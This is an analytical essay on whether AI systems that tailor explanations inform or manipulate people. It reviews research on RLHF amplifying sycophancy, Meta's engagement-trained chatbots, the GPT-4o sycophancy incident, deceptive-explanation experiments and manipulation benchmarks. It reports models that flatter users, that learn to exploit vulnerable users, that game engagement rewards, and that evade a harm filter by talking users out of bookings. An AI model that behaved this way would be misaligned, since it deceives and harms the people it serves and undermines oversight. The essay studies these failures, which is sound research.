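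**The reader asks to be persuaded.** A patient who has decided to have an operation but expects to lose their nerve asks the surgeon to persuade them to go ahead if they waver. A comprehension score would then be the wrong measure of the surgeon's success, because the aim is to persuade. But this seems much less objectionable than persuading a patient who hasn't asked. Carroll and colleagues also think that someone could meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

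The request covers the aim but not every means of reaching it. The patient hasn't agreed to being told a false survival rate, and perhaps not to being made to feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman to stop her from going back on her decision to leave an abusive partner. This may be justified on balance, but it would still be better to find another way. If the patient now says they want to cancel, it is also hard to decide which of their wishes counts. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. The second answer is weaker evidence, because the persuasion may have produced the approval.

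**A bias leads to a correct belief.** The software tells the employee a lurid story about one newcomer who missed two payments and then defaulted. The employee correctly concludes that missed payments count for more when a credit history is short. But they believe this because the story was memorable, not because they understand why a short history gives a lender less information.

Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the belief itself is acceptable, although he would also ask whether the story drew too much attention to something of little relevance. Massimo Renzo, whose stricter account is also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a manipulator induces people to respond badly to their reasons, which can include doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Under Klenk's definition, whether the story was manipulative depends on whether anyone cared if it illustrated the reason,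 or cared only that it was remembered.

Teachers also use vivid examples, and a good test can sometimes distinguish teaching from manipulation. For example, the designers could ask the employee to predict the model's decision on an applicant with a short history and no missed payments. An employee who mainly remembers that a newcomer defaulted may predict a refusal when the model approves the loan. But if the bias and the truth lead to the same answer on every question, *T* is equally high for both explanations. Maximising *T* then does nothing to stop a system from using the bias, so the designers would have to restrict its methods as well as its aim.

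### Restricting the route to the objective

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove a system's incentive to control delicate parts of its surroundings. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, and the system would not be rewarded even for producing the right ones.

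Their method uses a causal influence diagram, which shows a system's decision, its reward and the things in between, with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose the diagram for the bank's software has four boxes: the explanation, the employee's understanding, the employee's trust in the bank, and the rating the employee gives. Arrows run from the explanation to understanding and to trust, and from each of those to the rating. The software can therefore raise its rating through either understanding or trust.

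A diagram allows an incentive to control trust if a path runs from the decision through trust to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects such paths with intention, since a system intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its reward. A path-specific objective removes the route through trust by scoring each explanation as if trust were what it would have been under a default explanation. In symbols, the software maximises

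*U*(*e*, *Z*₀)

where *U* is the reward and *Z*₀ is the delicate state under the default. Suppose the rating is the sum of understanding and trust, and that trust would be 5 by default.

| Explanation | Understanding | Trust afterwards | Ordinary objective | Trust held at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 13 | 9 |

Flattery scores higher under the ordinary objective, but the plain explanation scores higher under the path-specific one. An explanation may still change the employee's trust, but that change no longer adds to the software's score.

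Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way.

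Another test of the method used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a point for each click, and users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the preferences still drifted, somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Similarly, a reader of explanations might lose the habit of checking them even though nothing in the system's training rewarded that loss.

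The main objection is that designers have to know which paths are harmless. In the bank's diagram, understanding should affect trust, because learning whether the model applies its rule consistently gives an employee a reason to raise or lower their trust in it. If the designers block every path through trust, they also remove the incentive to give people good reasons for trust or distrust. To block only the path through flattery, they would have to know how much of a change in trust came from flattery and how much from understanding. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step without further assumptions, though simulations can.

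Understanding has the same problem because it consists of beliefs. If designers treat all of a student's beliefs as delicate, a mathematics tutor has no incentive to teach. Carroll and colleagues point out that a mathematics tutor would be useless if it didn't act on its incentive to change what students believe. Someone must therefore decide which beliefs the system may try to change, and Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision.

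The designers also have to choose the default for comparison, which might be no explanation, the bank's standard explanation or another chatbot's answer. Each could leave the employee with a different level of trust. Whichever default they choose, the designers have to measure trust, at least in part, before they can hold it fixed in their calculations.

Path-specific objectives are most promising for things that an explanation doesn't need to change, such as the employee's mood or dependence on the software. Even there, they remove the incentive to create a weakness but leave the incentive to use one that already exists. If the person in the river example falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way. Similarly, software with no incentive to increase an employee's trust could still exploit an employee who already trusts it too much.

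## What happens when systems are trained on people's reactions

A chatbot can learn to mislead people even if nobody designed it to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, each response receives a score called a reward, and engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward is based on a thumbs-up, the length of a visit or a return the next day, training encourages whatever raises the score, whether that is a clear explanation, a compliment or a false reassurance.

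Suppose the bank employee again types that missed payments matter less when the credit history is short, which is backwards. Some employees will welcome a correction, but others will prefer to hear that they have understood. If agreement gets more thumbs-up than correction, the bank's chatbot will learn to agree, and its ratings will rise while employees understand less.

### How a preference for agreement grows in training

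Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by

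e^(β*r*)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the response's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose that before training, the chatbot agrees with the employee's backwards rule 30% of the time. Agreement has a reward of 1.0, correction has a reward of 0.5, and β is 2. The multipliers are then about 7.4 and 2.7, and training raises the chance of agreement to 54%. Swapping the two rewards would lower it to 14% instead. A chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time afterward, so the risk is fairly low for a model that already almost always corrects the error.

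Real responses of the same kind differ in their rewards, so the direction depends on which kind has the higher average e^(β*r*). When β is large, a few agreeable responses with extremely high rewards can determine the direction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. Training on preferences therefore pushes towards the truth on most of these questions, but away from it on a large minority.

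They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the bank example the penalty would be 0.5, the gap between the two rewards. They haven't tested this in a full training run. It also needs a detector that can tell neutrality from soft endorsement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

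Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. They haven't tested this either, but chatbot users do rate responses to their own prompts when they press thumbs-up.

### Simulated users with known weaknesses

Williams and colleagues trained models directly on such ratings, with a second language model playing the users and rating the responses. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They labelled the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad, trained the model on both, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need two responses to the same prompt.

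| Setting | What raised the simulated user's rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how |
| Booking a ticket | Hearing nothing about an error the user couldn't see | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky action | Taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
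| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful advice could win their approval. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied independence. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to target them, encouraging harmful behaviour in them but giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer implied that the gameable users were gullible.

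Even a group this small can affect training. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and rate honest advice 0.3 and flattery 0.9, while ordinary users rate honest advice 0.8 and flattery 0.3. Honesty towards everyone earns an average of 0.790, and flattering everyone earns 0.312. Flattering only the gameable users earns 0.802, so training favours it. These ratings are invented, but the gain of only 0.012 shows that an average might be a poor measure of what happens to the people the model exploits.

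The remedies helped only partly. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. This was partly because the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

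Standard tests would have missed much of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in the therapy setting. When the researchers gave a model trained on that setting a private space to reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good, so such reasoning is poor evidence of whether a system informs or exploits people.

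Because Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, the experiment can't show how many real people approve of harmful advice or how easily a model could recognise them. They also call the feedback in the risky-action setting unrealistic. The experiment does support the claim that if a few people reward harmful responses and their messages reveal this, a model trained on approval can learn to single them out. The researchers cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF made models better at misleading real evaluators about whether answers were correct. That finding makes the mechanism more credible, though the harms in that study were milder.

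The experiments didn't confirm the worry that systems planning over longer periods manipulate more. When Williams and colleagues rewarded the model over conversations of up to ten steps, harm didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They suspect their training was too unstable at that length to test the idea properly.

### User ratings in commercial chatbots

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company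 believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

This is limited evidence about the effect of user ratings. OpenAI called its assessment early and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

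Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before launch, and it released the model because the small group of users who tried it liked it. Using the same kind of reaction for training and evaluation is risky, because a model that has learned to win users' approval will also win it during evaluation.

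OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should catch compliments that people tire of, but it won't catch an error that nobody discovers, such as an employee's lasting false belief about credit histories.

Meta trained a chatbot on an even narrower reaction, the heart a user can add to a response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will add one. Users added hearts to about 0.1% of messages. Those who did so early were more likely to use the chatbot again the following week, which is one reason the researchers chose this reaction.

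The training combined the heart reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward, users gave 9.7% more hearts than they did without it. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more, but the helpfulness score fell further. Safety scores fell in both versions. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Giving the heart reward too much weight made the model end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often left a heart as they said goodbye, so ending the conversation was an easy way to prompt one.

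The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom reacted to them with a heart. Corrections might score poorly for the same reason. Han and colleagues recommend checking factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety alongside the predicted hearts. They considered the version with a weight of 0.1 a reasonable balance.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger programme at Meta, which trained AI characters for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with engagement as the stated goal. The team could not directly adjust a model's parameters to raise engagement, so it trained reward models, mainly on annotators' judgements of which response was more engaging. It also selected training examples using predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In week-long trials, seven of eight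 successive releases increased engagement. Breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, rose by up to 8.8%, and depth, which reflects how much they used them, rose by up to 19.4%.

The one failure, version 12, came from optimising too hard for a stand-in for the real goal. According to the reward model trained on users' conversations, version 12 beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range. Yet its breadth barely changed and its depth fell by 2.9%. The team has since tried to keep such win rates below 65%.

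That limit keeps a faulty reward model from reducing engagement, but it doesn't protect users if engagement is itself a poor goal. People may want more conversation from an entertaining character, but when they want an explanation, more conversation may mean the explanation failed. If an employee has to ask four more questions about short histories, all four count as engagement.

### Whether people really prefer agreement

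Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people's preference for flattery was weak, although these cases might suggest that people reward it and models learn it. They used a language model to grade how far responses in three collections of human preferences agreed with users, and whether the users' claims were valid.

| Collection | Who judged | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
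|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing users | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But the collections differed on mistaken claims. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly preferred less agreeable responses. It therefore matters a great deal whom a developer asks, and what for. These figures fit with those of Shapira and colleagues, whose reward models favoured false agreement on only a minority of prompts. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three collections to see what would result.

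Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another experiment, the researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote marking instructions for each value and its opposite. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded a response for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge's instructions emphasised the values and 36.9% when they emphasised the opposites. The effect is modest, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

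The third experiment bears most directly on tailoring. In it, 14 models answered questions designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user, with or without a paragraph describing that user. The description raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a description of someone else made little difference. A user model can therefore make a chatbot less likely to correct people, even without retraining.

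The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so knowing the user doesn't inevitably cause it. The researchers also wrote the questions to suit the fictional users, which may have made the descriptions more influential than usual. They suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for correction. The bank could tell its chatbot which rule the employee has probably misunderstood without including the employee's opinions and personality.

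Sycophancy scores need careful reading too, because some of them count courtesy as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model rewrote people's comments to make them more receptive to the other person's point of view. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict, such as that someone was in the wrong, in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored much higher on measures of social sycophancy. A chatbot shouldn't get a worse score for saying it can see why the employee read the rule that way if it then corrects the mistake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their measure takes into account whether the claim needed correcting.

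### When reactions and benefit diverge

Social media platforms ranked posts by engagement long before chatbots were trained on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each participant with the latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they didn't prefer the political tweets it chose.

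Ranking by what participants said they wanted would have reduced the anger, but it might have shown them more posts from their own political side. Stated preferences are probably a better target than clicks, but people can sincerely want things that leave them no better informed.

The clearest evidence on learning comes from a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students practise mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or with only their usual materials. One tutor worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other had teachers' notes on each problem and instructions to give hints but not the answer. The students then took an exam without AI.

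| Group | Practice score compared with usual materials | Exam score compared with usual materials |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted tutor | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The experiment shows what training on students' reactions could reward, although it didn't test such training, since neither tutor had learned from those reactions. Training that rewarded higher practice scores would have favoured both tutors, even though the unrestricted one lowered exam results and the one with safeguards didn't reliably improve them. Students' ratings wouldn't have exposed the harm either, because those who used the unrestricted tutor didn't report learning less. The safeguards largely prevented the harm, which is a good reason to regulate the kind of help a tutor gives instead of assuming that AI help must damage learning.

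### How much personal data adds to persuasion

If a system trained on approval learned to persuade people, knowing more about them might make it much more effective. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In the study, 900 people debated online against another person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, which amounts to 81% higher odds of increased agreement (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

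Without the details, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over human opponents. But a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't show that the two conditions differ. The wide interval is also consistent with a much smaller benefit.

In a far larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Using personal data to tailor messages increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training models to persuade increased it by up to 51% in relative terms, and instructions on how to persuade by up to 27%. When these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

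This counts against the strongest fear about tailoring, which is that a system that knows someone well can lead them to believe almost anything. The larger study deserves more weight on the average effect because of its size and its range of models and issues. It also suggests that if a bank deleted its user models but still trained its chatbot to win employees' agreement, the main danger would remain.

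The result leaves a narrower worry, because knowing a person's politics is different from knowing which omission they won't notice, and a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, as in the example with 2% gameable users. The 7-point rise in inappropriate agreement doesn't contradict the small effect on persuasion, because it measures models' responses rather than changes in people's beliefs.

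### Gaze as a target

Gaze can serve as a target in much the same way as a rating. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, combine a language model with a second model that predicts gaze duration, the time readers' eyes first spend on each word. They don't retrain the language model. As it writes, the system scores possible continuations by

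log-probability + *w* × predicted gaze duration

where a negative *w* favours text that people should read quickly. Suppose the next word could be "applicants", with a log-probability of −0.7 and a predicted duration 0.9 standard deviations above average, or "people", with −1.2 and 0.2 below average. The language model alone would choose "applicants". If *w* is −2, the scores become −2.5 and −0.8, and the system chooses "people".

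The researchers tested stories written with *w* at −2, 0 and +2 on 12 native and 12 non-native speakers of English. Gaze durations changed in the intended direction, and readers rated stories with higher *w* as harder. Word length and how many people know each word explained most of the change. Increasing a text's difficulty was also easier than reducing it.

The experiment did not treat comprehension as an outcome. Participants answered one multiple-choice question after each story, only to check that they had paid attention. They answered 94.4% correctly, and the roughly eight wrong answers out of 144 are too few to tell whether any version improved understanding. Familiar words may well help language learners, but a text can also become easier to read by losing part of its meaning, as with the sentence simplifier.

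Säuberli and colleagues also describe two attempts to use gaze as feedback in place of ratings. Kiegeland and colleagues (2024) used eye movements as preferences when training a model to control the sentiment of its text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (2025) used artificial gaze data to help build a reward based on human preferences. Neither sentiment nor preference is the same as comprehension. Rewarding a model for long looks might lead it to write confusing sentences, while rewarding it for short looks might lead it to write sentences with little content. To train for understanding, engineers would need readers' answers to questions about each version of the text.

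## Testing whether a tailored explanation informs or steers

A team that tailors explanations needs to restrict what its software may change for each reader, and then run an experiment to see whether tailoring helps readers tell true claims from false ones. Restrictions can still allow misleading choices that nobody foresaw, and an experiment covers only the cases the researchers included.

### Restricting what the software can change

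Before any conversation begins, the bank should list the claims that every employee must receive about a decision. For the rejected loan application, the list might be:

- The applicant earned enough.
- The two missed payments led to the refusal.
- Missed payments count for more when a credit history is short.
- The same payments might not have disqualified someone with a fifteen-year history.

A person or a second language model then checks a sample of tailored explanations against the list. This prevents the software from leaving out the claim whose absence the employee is least likely to notice. An explanation should also fail the check if it puts a required claim behind a link. Kim and colleagues note that a slight change to the input can substantially change the meaning of an LLM's answer, so checking one explanation per type of reader isn't enough. Writing a list for each kind of decision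 takes staff time, and people who already know the subject have more to read.

The estimate of what the employee has understood should affect only the order of the claims, the vocabulary, the examples and the amount of detail. If the employee seems to have the rule about short histories backwards, the software can put that rule first and compare two applicants. It can't give another reason for the refusal or appeal to the employee's loyalty. This restriction prevents the estimate from determining the conclusion, but it also rules out some good teaching, such as holding back an exception until the learner has mastered the rule. The restriction is weakest on examples, because it would allow a lurid story about a newcomer who defaulted. The bank could approve a fixed set of examples, though these would fit each reader less well.

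The bank should not train the software on engagement data, such as ratings, reading time or return visits, or use that data to choose between versions, since repeatedly releasing the best-liked version favours whatever pleases people. Without this free, immediate data, the bank may be slow to notice that employees find the software tiresome. It can still count how many people give up, as long as a person investigates why and the software doesn't adjust itself to lower the number.

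People outside the product team should write the comprehension test and keep the questions from the developers. Employees should take it about a week later, and the results should cover everyone who received an explanation. This prevents the software from doing well by teaching to the test or by giving readers a brief sense of clarity. Testing this way is expensive, and some people won't come back. If 70% return, the bank has to start with about 430 employees to end with 300. Those who drop out may have understood least, so the team should also report the result with every missing person counted as having failed.

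Finally, the software should show employees what it has inferred about them and let them correct it or refuse tailoring. Otherwise a mistaken inference could affect every later answer without anyone noticing. Reading the display takes time and, as with the user-model dashboard, some people will turn off help they need. Anyone who refuses tailoring should get a standard explanation with the same claims.

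The display also has to appear early enough to be useful. In the experiment with the gaze-aware assistant, Danry and colleagues showed participants the analysis of their reading only after the conversation and the tests. This kept the display from influencing the scores, but it also meant participants couldn't correct a mistake in the analysis before it affected the help they received.

### Acceptance of true and false claims

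An explanation that informs people should make them more likely to accept true claims and less likely to accept false ones. To test this, researchers give the software a conclusion about the credit model and ask it to explain why the conclusion is right. Half the conclusions are true (e.g. a longer credit history would have helped the applicant) and half are false (e.g. a higher income would have helped). The software may use only facts from the applicant's file, so a reader who understands the model has a chance of noticing that a false conclusion doesn't follow. The reader then accepts or rejects the conclusion.

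The figures in this example are invented. The last two columns give the share of correct answers, which depends on how many of the test's claims are true.

| Explanation | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Gap | Correct if 50% of claims are true | Correct if 90% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 70% | 70% |
| Version A | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% | 80% |
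| Version B | 85% | 50% | 35 points | 67.5% | 81.5% |

Readers of version B accept more true claims than any other group, so a bank that asked only whether employees accepted its explanations would choose version B. But these readers also accept half of the false claims. Version B narrows the gap between the two acceptance rates from 40 points to 35, while version A widens it to 60. If 90% of the claims in a test were true, version B would score higher than version A despite this problem. Researchers should therefore report the acceptance rates for true and false claims separately.

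The gap can itself mislead. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say yes. It measures the ability by

*d*′ = *z*(true claims accepted) − *z*(false claims accepted)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The generic explanation has a *d*′ of 1.05, version A 1.68 and version B 1.04. Version B's readers can therefore tell true from false about as well as before, but they have become readier to accept anything. That calls for a different repair from an explanation that confuses people, such as a less confident tone. It doesn't excuse version B, whose readers accept 20 more false claims in every 100.

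### Evidence that explanations can convince without informing

Researchers found something close to version B's pattern in experiments on AI advice before chatbots became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the answer.

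The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw the highlighted words. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and law questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, which may have taught people to rely on it less.

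They also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. On beer reviews, 70% still rated the AI's assistance as useful when a person had written the adaptive explanations, compared with 57% for the confidence score alone. A team that used such ratings to choose a version would have picked the adaptive explanation, even though it didn't reliably improve people's decisions.

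The AI's mistakes in that experiment were unintentional. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to justify a wrong answer. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw a verdict from GPT-3 and could revise their rating. About half saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a reason for it. A false verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by a further 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than false verdicts alone did.

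Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. This comparison is less convincing because deceptive explanations may have had more room to change ratings. Someone who correctly rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. Comparing final acceptance between readers who saw tailored explanations and readers who saw generic ones avoids this problem.

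Deception was less effective when the explanation's logic was faulty. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason didn't support the verdict than when it did. The drop for true headlines was similar (0.31) but not statistically significant. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly better protected, and those who said they knew more about a topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation. A bank therefore can't assume that experienced employees will catch a bad explanation. The concern extends beyond language models. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, cites work by Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) on manipulating people's trust with misleading explanations of opaque models.

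Newer models can also mislead in conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The LLM could substantially raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the LLM as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory, and they trusted AI more afterwards.

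Some results were more encouraging. Arguing against the theory produced more large changes in belief than promoting it did, and later corrections reversed the effect of promoting it. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while promoting the theory had little effect on them. What people accept can therefore differ from what they pass on, so the bank should also test what employees tell applicants.

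### Groups to compare

None of these experiments compared tailored explanations with generic ones, so they don't show whether a user model makes the problem worse. Four groups of readers would be enough to find out, if everyone judged both true and false claims:

- readers who get a generic explanation
- readers who get one tailored to their own profile, with no notice
- readers who get one tailored to their own profile and are told what the software inferred and changed
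- readers who get one tailored to somebody else's profile, with no notice

Results for true and false claims would then have these likely meanings.

| Comparison | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored and generic | Tailoring widens the gap | It helps readers judge claims |
| Tailored and generic | Tailoring raises both rates about equally | It makes any claim more convincing |
| Disclosed and undisclosed | No difference | The effect doesn't depend on hiding the tailoring |
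| Disclosed and undisclosed | Disclosure lowers only the acceptance of false claims | The notice prompts readers to check |
| Disclosed and undisclosed | Disclosure lowers both rates | Readers trust the software less in general |
| Own and another's profile | The gap is wider with the reader's own | Knowing this reader helps to inform them |
| Own and another's profile | No difference | The personal data adds nothing measurable |
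| Own and another's profile | The reader's own profile raises acceptance of false claims | The software uses what this reader won't question |

Swapping profiles works like a yoked control, except that it matches the kind of explanation instead of the timing of help. Tailored explanations may have more examples or simpler words than the generic one, which would help anybody, so the swap is the most informative comparison for a bank deciding whether to collect personal data. If another person's profile works just as well, the bank can keep the examples and delete the profiles. The swap has to pair people who differ, since exchanging the profiles of two new employees would change very little. The bank also has to hide the profile from readers in this group, or they would notice that it belongs to someone else.

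Finding no difference is reassuring only if the study was large enough to detect one. Even then, an influence that works equally well when disclosed can still be harmful, as the example of the guilt-tripping surgeon shows.

The false claims and undisclosed groups require some deception, so the researchers should use invented applicants, get consent in advance to withholding some details, and correct every false claim afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) ended its experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that participants had understood the debriefing. The reversal of belief in the conspiracy experiments suggests such corrections can work, though some participants may keep a false belief.

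### Manipulation benchmarks

Testing the model's responses without any readers would be cheaper. Akbulut and colleagues list several benchmarks for this. DarkBench tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics to keep people using a product. MACHIAVELLI covers deception, manipulation and power-seeking. PersuSafety tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks, and OpenDeception uses simulated conversations between AI agents. A team can run such tests on every new version of its software. But they measure only what the model does, so they can't show whether it would change a person's mind, which manipulation must do to succeed.

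Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. They then either talked with the model, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

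In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. Both versions changed people's opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions, so counting tactics was a poor guide to how much opinions changed. In the health conversations, however, the version told to manipulate was better at reversing people's initial preferences.

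People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups. These are correlations from many comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing, so some may be due to chance. The model may also have appealed to fear and guilt more often when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

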